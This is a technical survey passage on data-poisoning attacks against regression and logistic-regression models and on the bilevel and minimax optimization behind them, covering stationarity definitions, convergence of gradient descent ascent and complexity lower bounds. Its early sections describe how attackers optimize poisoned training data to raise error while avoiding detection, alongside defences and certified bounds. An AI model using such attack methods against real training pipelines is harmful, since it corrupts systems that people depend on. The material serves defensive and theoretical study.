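*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. The attacker wants to raise the model's error and avoid detection, and F combines these two aims, with a weight that sets how much each matters. An attacker who ignores detection may achieve nothing, because a learner who notices the attack may throw away the whole data set.

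Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the resulting problem is strongly NP-hard. The attacker's problem is generally non-convex even when the learner's is convex, so they settle for local optima. They approximate the hypergradient by differentiating through a limited number of the learner's training steps.

In the averaging example, suppose the learner starts from a fixed w and uses gradient descent with step size 0.1. After k steps, the derivative of w with respect to a is 0.1(1 − 0.8ᵏ), which underestimates the exact value of 0.1. The estimate is 0.02 after one step and about 0.089 after ten. In a model with many parameters, the estimate is worst along flat directions, where training is slowest.

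Existing defences generally protected poorly against attacks that put enough weight on avoiding detection, and sometimes made the model perform worse than no defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression that gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction, and uses that range to decide which training points to reject. Unlike most earlier defences, it can be used without knowing what fraction of the data is poisoned. It outperformed earlier defences when the attack was hard to detect and the number of poisoned points was large.

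The hypergradient formula fails if the learner's loss has kinks, as it does in the elastic net, a form of linear regression that penalises both the absolute values and the squares of its coefficients. The absolute-value penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. As the attack changes, a coefficient can switch between zero and non-zero, and the trained model has no derivative at that point.

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, deal with this by smoothing the learner's problem. They replace the kinked part with its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version that has a gradient everywhere, and add a small squared penalty. They then compute hypergradients at several nearby points, combine them to choose a direction, and gradually reduce the smoothing. They prove that, under certain local conditions, any limit point of the method is stationary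 for the original problem. The proof gives no bound on the number of steps.

In the poisoning experiment, the attacker could alter only the correct answers attached to the training examples. The squared size of the change was limited to roughly 1–5% of the squared size of the answers. With 100 training examples, the attack about doubled the error on the data the attacker was targeting, from 8.48 to between 16 and 17. A random search over 2,000 permitted attacks raised the error only to 11.3. The theorem requires hypergradients at 101 nearby points in each step, but using five worked just as well and took about a tenth of the time.

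### An exact reformulation for logistic regression

These methods all find attacks, but they can't show that no better attack exists. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) work on this problem in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Their attacker adds a fixed number of examples with fixed labels and chooses the examples' features, each between 0 and 1. F is the loss on the clean training data. The learner fits a logistic regression with a penalty of λ‖w‖², which makes G strongly convex. Exactly one model therefore satisfies G_w = 0, so this condition can replace the learner's minimisation without changing the problem.

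What remains is a problem with one level, but G_w = 0 is still a non-convex constraint. For each training example, let u be the model's score with its sign chosen so that the loss is log(1 + eᵘ). The constraint involves the slope of this loss, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Moreira Costa and colleagues treat p as a separate variable between 0 and 1 and use the inequality

log(1 + eᵘ) + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) − pu ≥ 0.

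The left side is zero only when p has the correct value. If the left sides for all the examples add up to at most zero, each one must be zero, so every p is correct. Multiplying the condition G_w = 0 by w shows that the products pu in that sum add up to −2λ‖w‖², so the requirement becomes a single convex inequality.

They then replace each poisoned example's features with the same features multiplied by p, which makes the condition G_w = 0 linear. They also rewrite the attacker's objective as a concave function, which is easy to maximise. Every step so far is exact, and the only non-convex parts left are products of two variables.

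Solving the problem by computer introduces approximation. Moreira Costa and colleagues used SCIP, a solver that repeatedly divides the range of each variable and computes an upper bound on the attacker's objective in every piece. An attack is globally optimal if its objective value matches the overall upper bound. The two values did not match within an hour in any of the 128 runs, which covered eight data sets, four attack sizes and four versions of the method.

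The new formulation gave much tighter bounds. With the direct formulation, the upper bound exceeded the loss from the best known attack by 4.2% to 227%, depending on the data set and the number of poisoned examples, compared with 4.2% to 78.3% for the new one. On a data set for detecting forged banknotes, with poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean ones, the best known attack raised the total clean loss to 210.0, and the upper bound was 248.6. Up to the solver's numerical tolerances, no attack within those limits can beat the known one by more than about 18%. A learner can use a bound like this to guarantee that the loss from such attacks won't exceed a certain level, which it can't do with an attack found by hypergradients.

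Moreira Costa and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy separately, using attacks from a fast local solver. Adding poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean ones lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on a set of spam emails and by 1.4 points on a breast cancer data set. Going from 5% to 20% on the spam data raised the attacker's objective from about 908 to 998 but barely changed the accuracy. The attacker was maximising the loss, which can rise when a model becomes more confident in its mistakes, even if it doesn't make more of them.

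## What does a first-order stationary point guarantee?

A definition of a first-order stationary point in a game has to specify which player's small changes count and whether the other player may respond to them. Several definitions are in use, and a point can satisfy one while being far from satisfying another.

The simplest definition asks for both partial gradients to be small. Suppose x minimises f, y maximises it, and f_x and f_y are the gradients in each variable. If neither player has constraints, the condition is

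‖f_x(x, y)‖ ≤ ε and ‖f_y(x, y)‖ ≤ ε.

First-order stationarity tests small changes by each player while the other stays fixed. The order of play doesn't matter, because the same two gradients would have to be small if y led and x followed.

### Players with constraints

A constrained player can be at its optimum and still have a large gradient. If a follower maximises y over the interval from −1 to 1, its best choice is y = 1, where the gradient is still 1 but the follower can't increase y any further. There are two common ways to account for this.

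The projected-gradient mapping takes a step of size 1/L along the gradient, projects the result back onto the permitted set, and multiplies the distance moved by L:

L‖P(y + f_y/L) − y‖, where P is the projection.

At y = 1 the projection undoes the step, so the mapping is zero.

The normal-cone residual is the fastest rate at which a player can improve by moving in a permitted direction. The normal cone at y is the set of vectors η with η·(y′ − y) ≤ 0 for every permitted y′, so no permitted move has a positive component along any of them. The residual is the distance from the follower's gradient f_y to this cone, or from −f_x to the corresponding cone for the leader. In the interior of the permitted set, the cone contains only the zero vector, so the residual is the gradient's norm. At y = 1, the cone contains every vector pointing right, so the residual is zero.

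Zhang, Xu and So (2026) warn in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* that a small projected-gradient mapping does not imply a small normal-cone residual at the same point. In the example with L = 1 and y = 0.99, the projected step moves y by only 0.01, so the mapping is 0.01. The residual is 1 because the follower can still improve at the full rate over the short remaining distance.

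The residual is never smaller than the mapping, so a bound on the residual also bounds the mapping. To convert in the other direction, an algorithm can take one projected step and return the resulting point, which is y = 1 here. The residual at the new point is at most twice the mapping at the old one, and computing it takes one more gradient evaluation.

*Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls a pair (x, y) ε-game-stationary if each player's normal-cone residual is at most ε. Zhang and colleagues measure stationarity by the square root of the sum of the two squared residuals, which changes the measure by at most a factor of √2.

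### The quality of a single attack

In adversarial training, the learner may want to know how well the search for each input's perturbation has converged. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For a perturbation a that may change each pixel by at most r, it is

c(a) = max over permitted a′ of (a′ − a)·g,

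where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, evaluated at a. FOSC is therefore the largest increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts from any permitted change. It has the closed form

c(a) = r‖g‖₁ − a·g,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, so it costs almost nothing once the attacker has computed the gradient.

Suppose an image has two pixels, r is 0.1, the gradient is (3, −2) and the current perturbation is (0.1, 0). Then FOSC is 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The first pixel contributes nothing because it has moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. The second could still move from 0 to −0.1, which would raise the loss by a predicted 0.2. FOSC is zero exactly when every pixel either has zero gradient or has reached its limit in the direction that raises the loss.

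If the loss were concave in a, the linear approximation would never underestimate a gain, so no permitted attack could raise the loss by more than c(a) above its current value. A neural network's loss is generally not concave in its input, so an attack with a FOSC of zero can be much weaker than the strongest permitted one.

### Danskin's theorem

The measures so far hold the other player still. A leader in a zero-sum game cares about the value function Φ(x), the loss after the follower's best response, and Danskin's theorem describes its slope. Suppose the follower's set is closed and bounded, and f and f_x are continuous in x and y together. Then the slope of Φ at x in the direction d is

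max over best responses y of f_x(x, y)·d.

If there is only one best response y\*(x), the value function has an ordinary gradient there:

∇Φ(x) = f_x(x, y\*(x)).

The leader can compute the follower's response, hold it fixed, and differentiate f with respect to x alone. This works because the follower is at its optimum, so its small adjustment when x changes has no first-order effect on f. The second term of the hypergradient vanished in zero-sum poisoning for the same reason.

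When the follower's problem is strongly concave, it has exactly one best response. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) shows that Φ is then smooth with constant (1 + κ)L, and that the best response moves at most κ times as far as x does. When the problem is concave but not strongly concave, there may be many best responses and Φ can have kinks. At a kink, f_x at any best response is still a subgradient, meaning one of the slopes that meet there or a slope in between.

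Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for updating w in adversarial training as if the attack were fixed. Wang and colleagues note that the theorem's exact assumptions don't hold for networks with common components that have kinks, such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

The theorem also requires a globally best response, and an attack found by following gradients may be only locally best. A function from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), can illustrate the problem:

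f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π.

At x = 0.1 the follower's best response is just above π, where f_x is about 0.63, so the leader should reduce x. There is also a local maximum just above −π, where f_x is about −0.62. A leader who trains against that local maximum will increase x, which raises the worst-case loss.

### Kinks and the Moreau envelope

Kinks in Φ make it hard to define an approximately stationary x. Let f(x, y) = xy, with y between −1 and 1. The follower plays 1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative, so Φ(x) = |x|. At x = 0.01 the leader is very close to the best choice, but the slope of Φ is 1, just as it is at x = 100. For any ε below 1, only x = 0 has a subgradient of size at most ε. As Lin and colleagues point out, finding an approximate solution in this sense is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

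Optimization stationarity avoids this by replacing Φ with its Moreau envelope:

min over z of Φ(z) + L‖x − z‖².

This is the envelope with parameter 1/(2L). A point x is ε-optimization-stationary if the envelope's gradient at x has norm at most ε. When f is L-smooth, Φ curves downwards no faster than −(L/2)‖x‖². The added quadratic curves upwards faster than that, so there is exactly one minimising z, written x̂, and the envelope's gradient is 2L(x − x̂).

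A small gradient therefore means that x is within ε/(2L) of x̂, where Φ has a subgradient of size at most ε. This guarantees that x is close to a nearly stationary point, even if the slope at x itself is large.

In the xy game, L is 1. When |x| ≤ ½, the minimising z is 0, so the envelope is x² and its gradient is 2x. At x = 0.01 the gradient is 0.02, while the slope of Φ is 1. When |x| > ½, the envelope's gradient has size 1, so the smoothing doesn't make distant points appear nearly stationary.

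The pair (0.01, 0) also has a small game residual, 0.01, because the leader's gradient is y = 0 and the follower's is x = 0.01. But the follower's best response to x = 0.01 is y = 1, and at (0.01, 1) the leader's gradient is 1, so the residual is 1. An algorithm that has found a good x may therefore still need to find a y that makes the pair game-stationary.

### Converting between game and optimization stationarity

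Lin and colleagues quantify this extra work. Their version of game stationarity applies the projected-gradient mapping to the follower. If the follower's problem is concave, they can turn an ε-optimization-stationary x into a game-stationary pair with accuracy of order ε using on the order of 1/ε² additional gradients, or 1/ε⁴ if the gradients are noisy.

The reverse conversion needs no more gradients, but it loses accuracy. Guaranteeing that x is optimization-stationary to order ε requires the pair to be game-stationary to order ε². The function f(x, y) = ½x²y, with both variables between −1 and 1, shows that the square is sometimes necessary. At (0.1, 0), the leader's gradient is 0 and the follower's is 0.005. But the follower's best response is y = 1, so Φ(x) = ½x², which has slope 0.1 at x = 0.1. The envelope's gradient there is about 0.08. Moving to x = 0.01 cuts the game residual by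 a factor of 100 but the slope of Φ by only a factor of 10. Although the follower's gradient is tiny, the follower can still move far, and the leader's gradient changes as it does.

Strong concavity prevents this. If the follower's residual is δ, then y is within δ/μ of the best response, and f_x(x, y) differs from ∇Φ(x) by at most Lδ/μ = κδ. When both residuals are at most ε/κ, the gradient of Φ has norm at most 2ε. To get from a stationary point of Φ to one of f, the algorithm keeps x fixed and moves y towards the best response, which takes on the order of κ log(1/ε) gradient evaluations, or 1/ε² noisy ones.

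The number of gradients that even the best possible algorithm needs depends on the stationarity measure. For a concave follower, Pan and colleagues prove that the optimal number grows as 1/ε³ for optimization stationarity and 1/ε^(5/2) for game stationarity. Reaching optimization stationarity by first finding an ε²-game-stationary pair would take about 1/ε⁵ gradients, so it is better to aim for optimization stationarity directly.

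### When the players have different objectives

In a general-sum game, the follower's reaction does have a first-order effect on the leader, and Danskin's shortcut no longer applies. Hypergradient stationarity requires the norm of the hypergradient to be at most ε:

‖F_x − G_xy G_yy⁻¹ F_y‖ ≤ ε, evaluated at y = y\*(x).

Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm*, stress that requiring a small hypergradient differs from requiring small F_x and G_y. The mean-estimation attack is an extreme case, because F_a is always zero and G_w is zero whenever the learner has finished training. Every attack therefore meets the condition on partial gradients, but only a = 0, where the attack does nothing, also has a hypergradient of zero. The two most damaging attacks, a = 5 and a = −5, are also stationary when the limits on a are included, because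 the hypergradient there points out of the permitted range.

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) defines a version of stationarity for games with one leader and several followers, who respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves. A set of choices is an ε-stationary Stackelberg equilibrium if no follower can reduce its own loss by more than ε by deviating alone, and the leader's hypergradient has norm at most ε.

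The same ε bounds a difference in loss for the followers and a slope for the leader, which can be quite different in size. A single follower with a μ-strongly convex loss can be within ε of its minimum loss and still be √(2ε/μ) away from its best response. With ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, that distance is about 0.14. A hypergradient computed at the follower's actual choice can therefore be off by much more than 0.01.

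### Stationary points where both players do badly

None of these conditions distinguishes a player's best point from its worst. Let f(x, y) = −x² + y², with both variables between −1 and 1. Both gradients are zero at the origin, so the pair is exactly game-stationary. But the leader, who minimises over x, is at the maximum of −x², and the follower, who maximises over y, is at the minimum of y², so either player would gain by moving in either direction.

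Optimization stationarity does not rule out bad solutions here either. The value function, 1 − x², and its Moreau envelope are both flat at x = 0. Yet x = 0 gives the leader a worst-case loss of 1, the highest possible, while x = 1 or x = −1 reduces it to 0.

Lin and colleagues argue that optimization stationarity suits adversarial training because practitioners want a robust classifier and don't need the attack itself. That is a good reason to measure only the leader's choice. They also say that any stationary point of Φ corresponds to a robust classifier, but this doesn't follow, because a stationary point can be a local maximum of the worst-case loss.

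An optimal pair can also fail the test for game stationarity. In the game 0.2xy − cos y, the leader's best choice is x = 0, and the follower's best responses are π and −π. Jin and colleagues point out that neither of these optimal pairs is stationary, because the leader's partial gradient is about 0.63 at one and −0.63 at the other. The only game-stationary pair with x = 0 is (0, 0), where the follower is at its worst point. However, x = 0 is optimization-stationary, because Φ has its minimum there and the envelope's gradient is zero.

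### Adding conditions on curvature

Second derivatives can exclude points like the origin of −x² + y². The older approach is to look for a local Nash equilibrium, where x is a local minimum with y held fixed and y is a local maximum with x held fixed. This requires f to have no negative curvature in x and no positive curvature in y. Some simple games have no such point, including sin(x + y), an example from Jin and colleagues in which f_xx and f_yy are always equal. At every stationary point both are 1 or both are −1, so one player is at its worst choice given the other's.

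They argue that the local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target anyway, because it belongs to games with simultaneous moves. Their alternative, the local minimax point, lets the follower respond. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of it,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over ‖y′ − y\*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(x, y′).

The first inequality means the follower can't gain by a small move. The second means the leader can't gain by a small move once the follower has adjusted. The follower's adjustment may be larger than the leader's move, but its bound h(δ) must shrink to zero with δ. In the sin(x + y) game, every point with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point, because after any small change by the leader, the follower can bring the sum back to π/2 and the value back to 1.

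If f is twice differentiable and both gradients are zero, two conditions are enough to make a point a strict local minimax point:

- f_yy is negative definite, so the follower is at a strict local maximum.
- f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive definite. This matrix is the curvature of the leader's loss when the follower adjusts to each change in x.

The function −x² + 5xy − y² satisfies both conditions at the origin. With y fixed at 0, the leader's loss is −x², which is largest at x = 0, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the follower responds to x with y = 2.5x, which makes the leader's loss 5.25x², so x = 0 is the leader's best choice.

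Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, but neither kind of point always exists. A globally optimal pair may not be a local minimax point, as in the game 0.2xy − cos y. Jin and colleagues prove that a globally optimal pair is one if all the follower's local maxima are also global and f is strongly concave in y near them.

At about the same time, Fiez and colleagues developed the differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which also covers general-sum games. At such an equilibrium, the follower's gradient G_y is zero, the follower's best response nearby is a smooth function of x, the leader's hypergradient is zero, and the leader's loss along that response has a positive definite Hessian. In zero-sum games, these equilibria are the same as strict local minimax points.

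The curvature is harder to compute in a general-sum game. The hypergradient contains G_xy and G_yy, so differentiating it produces third derivatives of the follower's loss. In zero-sum games these drop out because they are multiplied by F_y, which is zero at the equilibrium.

### Which points do gradient methods converge to?

In gradient descent ascent, the leader steps along −f_x and the follower steps along f_y. Let γ be the follower's step size divided by the leader's. A stationary point is stable if play that starts close enough converges to it. Whether a point is stable can depend on γ.

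The origin is a strict local minimax point of −x² + 5xy − y², but players taking very small steps converge to it only if γ is greater than 1. If their step sizes are equal, they circle the origin in the limit of vanishingly small steps and spiral outwards at any fixed step size.

The function 2x² + 5xy + y² has the opposite problem. At the origin, the follower is at its worst point, but gradient descent ascent with very small steps converges there whenever γ is less than 2, because the leader's steps pull play back toward the origin faster than the follower's steps push it away.

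Jin and colleagues prove that no fixed ratio γ makes every strict local minimax point stable for every function. As γ goes to infinity, the stable points become exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly for some degenerate points where f_yy is not invertible. An infinite ratio is impractical because the leader would have to stop moving.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) improves on this by considering one stationary point at a time. Each strict local minmax point is stable for every γ above some finite threshold, and every other non-degenerate stationary point is unstable for every γ above its own threshold. Each threshold depends on the second derivatives at that point, which a player doesn't know in advance.

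*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) finds that gradient algorithms can converge to local minimax points in the non-degenerate case but often fail to in the degenerate case.

The leader can also follow the hypergradient and move much more slowly than the follower. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the only stable stationary points of these dynamics are differential Stackelberg equilibria. At a stationary point, a small move by the follower doesn't change the leader's hypergradient to first order. Stability therefore depends separately on the follower's curvature and on the leader's curvature after the follower responds, and the definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium sets conditions on the same two curvatures. If play starts near such an equilibrium and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates, it converges there with probability 1, even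 with noisy gradients.

In general-sum games, the same dynamics can cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. Zenati and colleagues propose an update whose attractors all satisfy both curvature conditions. It reached a valid local equilibrium in all 500 of their non-convex trials, taking a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the closest competing methods that also never failed. However, each iteration requires a lot of computation because it inverts a matrix of second derivatives covering both players' variables.

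These results are local, so they apply only once play is already near an equilibrium. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (2021), obtain a global result for followers without constraints whose problem is strongly concave. It also covers followers that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

‖f_y(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y)),

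which allows some non-concave problems but makes every stationary y a global maximum. For these games, a stationary point that is not a strict local minimax point is unstable at every γ. If γ is at least 7κ², the steps are small enough, and every saddle point of the dynamics has a direction along which play moves away, gradient descent ascent converges to a strict local minimax point from almost every starting point.

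The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, because play can linger near a saddle point before leaving it. The paper does prove that play reaches a point where both gradients are at most ε within about 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, but that point could be close to a saddle.

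## How fast can a stationary point be found when the follower's problem is concave?

If the follower's problem is concave, the number of gradient evaluations the leader needs grows as a fixed power of 1/ε. With exact gradients and a strongly concave follower, the best methods need about √κ/ε² evaluations, which is √κ times the one-player benchmark. The power of 1/ε is higher without strong concavity or with noisy gradients.

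Some attackers face a concave problem. Suppose the training data fall into groups and the attacker chooses the weight yᵢ on each group's average loss ℓᵢ(w), with the weights adding up to 1. The total loss, the sum of yᵢℓᵢ(w), is linear in y, so it is concave but not strongly concave. Zhang, Xu and So give robust learning over groups as one application of their theory.

An attacker who perturbs inputs usually faces a non-concave problem, but penalizing the size of the perturbation can make it strongly concave. If the loss is 1-smooth in a, subtracting γ‖a‖² gives a strong-concavity constant μ of at least 2γ − 1. This bound is 1 when γ = 1 but only 0.01 when γ = 0.505. A smaller penalty allows a more powerful attacker, but it also increases κ, so the learner's problem takes more computation.

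### Gradient descent ascent with two step sizes

With a separate step size for each player, the update in gradient descent ascent is

x_new = x − η_x f_x(x, y)

y_new = P(y + η_y f_y(x, y))

Here P projects onto the follower's permitted set, and one oracle call returns both gradients. Lin and colleagues use a step size of order 1/L for the follower and a much smaller one, of order 1/(κ²L), for the leader.

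The leader needs to know the follower's best response to compute ∇Φ(x). Using the follower's current y instead causes a gradient error of at most L times the distance from y to the best response. The method works if y stays close to the best response as x changes.

One ascent step of size 1/L reduces the follower's distance to its best response by at least a fraction 1/κ, while a leader's step of length s can move the best response by up to κs. If the leader keeps taking steps of length s, these two effects balance at a distance of at most κ²s. The error in the leader's gradient is at most L times this distance, which is κ²Lη_x‖f_x‖ because s = η_x‖f_x‖. Choosing η_x = 1/(4κ²L) limits the error to a quarter of the gradient the leader is using, so the leader still moves downhill on Φ.

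The factor κ² therefore combines how far the follower's best response can move with how slowly the follower approaches it. If κ = 100, the best response can move up to 100 times as far as the leader does, and the follower may close only 1% of the remaining distance per step, so the leader's step size has to be about 10,000 times smaller than the follower's.

Each of the leader's steps lowers Φ by an amount of order η_xε², or ε²/(κ²L). Dividing Δ by this decrease, as in the one-player benchmark, shows that the method needs on the order of κ²LΔ/ε² steps.

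The leader's steps vary in length, so the full proof bounds the sum of the squared distances over the whole run by the sum of the squared gradients. Because the follower may start far from its best response, the proof also adds a term of order κL²D²/ε², where D is the diameter of the follower's set. The guarantee applies to an iterate picked at random from the run, so some iterates must be nearly stationary, but the last one may not be.

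### Can better step sizes help?

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, shows that no fixed ratio between the two step sizes can improve the κ²/ε² bound for followers that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, provided that the step sizes never grow. Ratios above κ² slow the leader down, and ratios below some constant times κ² can prevent it from ever reaching a stationary point.

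In the game behind the second claim, the leader's choice x has two coordinates and the value function is simply ½‖x‖². The leader still circles the minimum indefinitely. The part of the follower's choice that affects the leader stays 90 degrees behind the best response, so the leader always moves at right angles to the direction of the minimum.

Some of Ha's games are not strongly concave for the follower, so the theorem leaves open whether gradient descent ascent can improve on κ²/ε² in the strongly concave case. For the broader class, a variant called Smoothed-AGDA needs only about κ/ε² gradients. It adds a quadratic term that pulls the leader towards a slowly moving reference point. Ha cites a lower bound of the same order by Pan and Li, so no deterministic method that uses only gradients can do better for this class.

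### Proximal steps

Proximal methods replace the leader's gradient step with a small optimisation problem. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) have the leader approximately solve

x_new = the x that minimises Φ(x) + L‖x − x_old‖².

This minimiser is the point x̂ from the definition of the Moreau envelope, so the envelope's gradient at x_old is 2L(x_old − x_new). Because x_old is also a candidate in the minimisation, each step lowers Φ by at least L‖x_new − x_old‖², which equals the squared norm of the envelope's gradient divided by 4L. The gradient's norm therefore falls below ε after at most about 4LΔ/ε² proximal steps. This count does not depend on κ, because the argument does not require Φ to be smooth.

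Each proximal step is itself a game:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y) + L‖x − x_old‖².

The added term makes the leader's part of the game strongly convex, with a condition number of about 3, and Sion's theorem lets the two players swap order. The algorithm can then find the best x for any given y with little computation and focus on improving y.

Lin and colleagues use Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum by carrying each step further in the direction of the last one. Ordinary gradient ascent takes about κ steps to reduce the error in a strongly concave problem by a fixed factor, and the accelerated method takes about √κ. The total is therefore √κ·LΔ/ε² gradients, times logarithms of 1/ε and of the other constants.

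### Extragradient steps

The logarithms come from solving each small game to a preset accuracy before moving on. Zhang, Xu and So avoid this by taking extragradient steps. Each step makes a trial move, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original point.

The game f(x, y) = xy shows what this achieves. Both players start at (1, 0) and use a step size of ½. Gradient descent ascent moves to (1, 0.5), which increases the distance to the solution at the origin from 1 to 1.12. The extragradient method uses (1, 0.5) only as a trial point. It computes the gradients there, 0.5 for the leader and 1 for the follower, and applies them at (1, 0). This moves the players to (0.75, 0.5) and reduces the distance to 0.90.

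Zhang, Xu and So add a quadratic penalty on distance from a centre, as in a proximal step, but move the centre after every extragradient step instead of waiting for the players to solve the game. Moving the centre shifts the solution the players are tracking, which increases their error. It also lowers a regularised version of the value function, and the proof shows that this decrease is large enough to offset the added error.

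Each iteration uses at most three gradient evaluations. Reaching either optimization or game stationarity takes on the order of √κLΔ/ε² evaluations, plus a lower-order number for initialization. The main term has no logarithmic factors.

### Followers without strong concavity

If the follower's problem is concave but not strongly concave, its best response can jump, as it does at x = 0 in the game with payoff xy and y between −1 and 1. The tracking argument for gradient descent ascent then fails.

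Lin and colleagues instead track how far f at the follower's current y falls below f at the best response. This gap changes slowly when x does, as long as f is not too steep in x. Their proof requires the leader's step size to shrink as ε⁴, and the bound rises to 1/ε⁶.

A faster approach is to subtract a small penalty, (μ/2)‖y‖², from the follower's objective, which makes the problem strongly concave, and then use a method with √κ/ε² complexity. The penalty must be small enough that a solution of the altered game is also an approximate solution of the original. How small it must be depends on the stationarity measure.

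For game stationarity, if every permitted y has norm at most D, the penalty changes the follower's gradient by at most μD. Setting μ = ε/D keeps this change within ε. The condition number κ is then LD/ε, so √κ/ε² becomes 1/ε^(5/2), ignoring the constants L and D.

Optimization stationarity requires a smaller penalty. The penalty changes the value function by at most μD²/2, but it can change the gradient of that function's Moreau envelope by as much as 2D√(Lμ). Keeping that change below ε requires μ to be of order ε²/(LD²). Then κ is of order 1/ε², so √κ/ε² becomes 1/ε³.

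In 2020, Lin and colleagues reached both rates up to logarithmic factors. Two groups have since removed those factors and proved that the resulting rates are optimal. Zhang, Xu and So use the same extragradient method. Pan and colleagues still solve a sequence of small games, but they start each solve from the solver's full state at the end of the previous one, including its momentum. Each solve then only has to reduce the error by a fixed fraction, however small ε is.

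The optimality proof by Pan and colleagues covers every deterministic method that uses only function values and gradients. The proof by Zhang, Xu and So covers projected zero-respecting methods, which leave a coordinate at zero until a gradient or a projection is nonzero in that coordinate. Most standard gradient methods belong to this class.

### The chain behind the lower bounds

A version of the chain that Carmon and colleagues used for the one-player lower bound appears in Zhou (2026), *Near-Optimal Complexity of Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*:

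F(x) = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½ Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₊₁)² + Σ Γ(xⱼ).

Γ is a fixed function that is flat at 0 and 1 but slopes in between. At the origin, the gradient is −1 in the first coordinate and zero in the others. Once x₁ has moved, the gradient in x₂ becomes nonzero, but the gradient in x₃ is still zero. Each query therefore reveals at most one new coordinate.

Without Γ, a method could make the gradient small by decreasing the coordinates gradually from 1 to 0 along the chain. Because Γ slopes between those values, a gradual decrease leaves a large gradient somewhere along the chain. The gradient's norm stays above ¼ as long as the last two coordinates are zero, so a zero-respecting method can't get the norm to ¼ or below until it makes at least one of them nonzero.

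If F is rescaled so that the gradient stays above ε, F decreases by order ε²/L per link of the chain. A total decrease of Δ therefore allows on the order of LΔ/ε² links, which reproduces the one-player lower bound.

In a game, the follower can increase the number of queries needed to get from one leader coordinate to the next. The construction places a path of about √κ follower coordinates between each pair of neighbouring leader coordinates, and each query moves information only one coordinate along the path. This raises the total number of queries to √κLΔ/ε². Longer paths would not raise it further, because the follower's strong concavity makes the effect of one end on the other decay exponentially once the path is much longer than √κ.

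For a merely concave follower, μ can shrink with ε, so the paths can be longer. Under optimization stationarity, their length can grow as 1/ε, which gives the 1/ε³ bound. Wu, Gu and Yang also prove this bound for zero-respecting methods. They must keep the follower's best responses inside its bounded set, because hitting the boundary would change the value function and could destroy the hard example.

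Game stationarity needs a different chain because the residual must remain large for every y the follower could choose, including boundary points where a constraint can cancel part of the gradient.

A method that is not zero-respecting could query a point with every coordinate nonzero and learn about the whole chain at once. Pan and colleagues prevent this by rotating the coordinate system. A deterministic method's next query depends only on the answers so far, so they can construct a hard function for each method by choosing a rotation in which its queries have no component in the directions it has not yet discovered.

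### Noisy gradients

A noisy oracle returns the correct gradient on average, with variance at most σ². Suppose the gradient component for the next coordinate in the chain has size g. For that component, the oracle can return g/p with probability p and zero otherwise. The average is still g, and the variance is about g²/p, so p can be as small as about g²/σ². The method then needs about σ²/g² queries to find each new coordinate.

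With one player, g is of order ε, and the bound scales as 1/ε⁴. Zhou (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, makes each link depend on a follower's gradient of size only ε/√κ. Each link then takes κσ²/ε² queries, and the total rises to κLΔσ²/ε⁴.

*Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) independently proves the same κ/ε⁴ lower bound, for both the gradient of Φ and the gradient of its Moreau envelope. The best earlier lower bound grew only as κ^(1/3). The new bound matches the rate of SAPD+, a proximal method from 2024. Noisy gradient descent ascent has a weaker guarantee of κ³/ε⁴, because it takes κ²/ε² steps and averages about κσ²/ε² gradient estimates at each step.

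These rates leave out terms that can matter. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, give a fuller count, which is correct up to logarithms even for randomised methods with no restriction on their queries:

√κLΔ/ε² + κLΔσ²/ε⁴ + κ²σ²/ε² + √κ log(G/(ε√κ)).

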